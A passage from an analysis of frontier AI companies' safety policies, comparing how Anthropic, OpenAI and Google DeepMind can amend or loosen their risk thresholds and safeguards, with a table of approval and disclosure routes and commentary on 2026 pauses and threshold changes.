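The commenter and Karnofsky agree that Anthropic could not have secured its models against states in time. The commenter, who has only an amateur background in computer security, says they repeatedly warned Anthropic employees about this. If both are right, Anthropic either misjudged what it could achieve or let people rely on the promise for too long. Abandoning an impossible goal may have been right, but outsiders now have reason to doubt Anthropic's next ambitious promise.

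Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a policy. The events of 2026 do not clearly prove him wrong. OpenAI's pauses were short or partial and followed a breach as well as the crossing of a threshold, and Anthropic's November pause applied to general releases. But both companies accepted a delay without waiting for their rivals, which weakens the case for dropping every rule that might require a short delay.

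### Changes since February 2026

The most important later change came in July, when Anthropic reworded the automated-research threshold, making its two commitments to delay harder to trigger. Anthropic still declared the reworded threshold met four months later.

The May change to the threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify as stricter or looser, because Anthropic raised the ability required and lowered the harm required. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help attackers cause damage "far beyond" that of disasters such as COVID-19. Under version 3.4, a model must be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

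The April updates work against this loosening by confirming that Anthropic is free to pause and by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. A review could expose a weak marginal-risk argument, but it would not restore any safeguard that Anthropic had stopped requiring.

### What must happen before a requirement changes

The table compares the conditions for lowering a requirement or for going ahead because of what other developers do. Anthropic's old footnote was attached to its rule on policy changes, so using the footnote probably required the same approval as a policy change.

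| Route | What must happen first | What the public must learn | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2: competitor footnote | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and endangers the world | The overall risk, including Anthropic's own; probably the new text before it takes effect | Probably the board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: ordinary amendment | No outside event | The new text, before it takes effect | The board, after consulting the trust |
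| Anthropic, version 3.4: ordinary amendment | No outside event | The new text, by the day it takes effect | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: marginal-risk argument | Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high | A comparison with competitors and an account of its advocacy, in a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the argument plays a major role |
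| OpenAI, version 2: competitor clause | OpenAI confirms that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | The adjustment, with information showing that OpenAI is still more protective | The clause adds no approval of its own |
| OpenAI, version 2: baseline risk | Other companies' models have crossed a threshold | The reasons for a major deployment; no separate notice about the baseline | The leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
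| Google DeepMind, version 3.1: matching others' security | Similar models have comparable security | No separate notice attached to this test | Google DeepMind, by its own assessment |

An ordinary amendment is the easiest route for Anthropic, because it needs no outside event and no finding about risk. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, but since version 3.0 Anthropic has been able to publish a change on the day it takes effect. If the developer in the example followed these rules, its board could approve a weaker standard on 15 April, publish it and apply it to the March model that afternoon. This would close the gap 66 days early without making the model any safer.

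The board's approval and the public change log make it harder to casually weaken a standard to close a gap, and a company needs some way to correct a bad standard. But Anthropic could still correct its standards while preventing an amendment from closing an existing gap. It could apply a weaker standard only to models that cross the threshold after the standard is published, or wait a few weeks before applying it so that outsiders can object, but its current policy requires neither.
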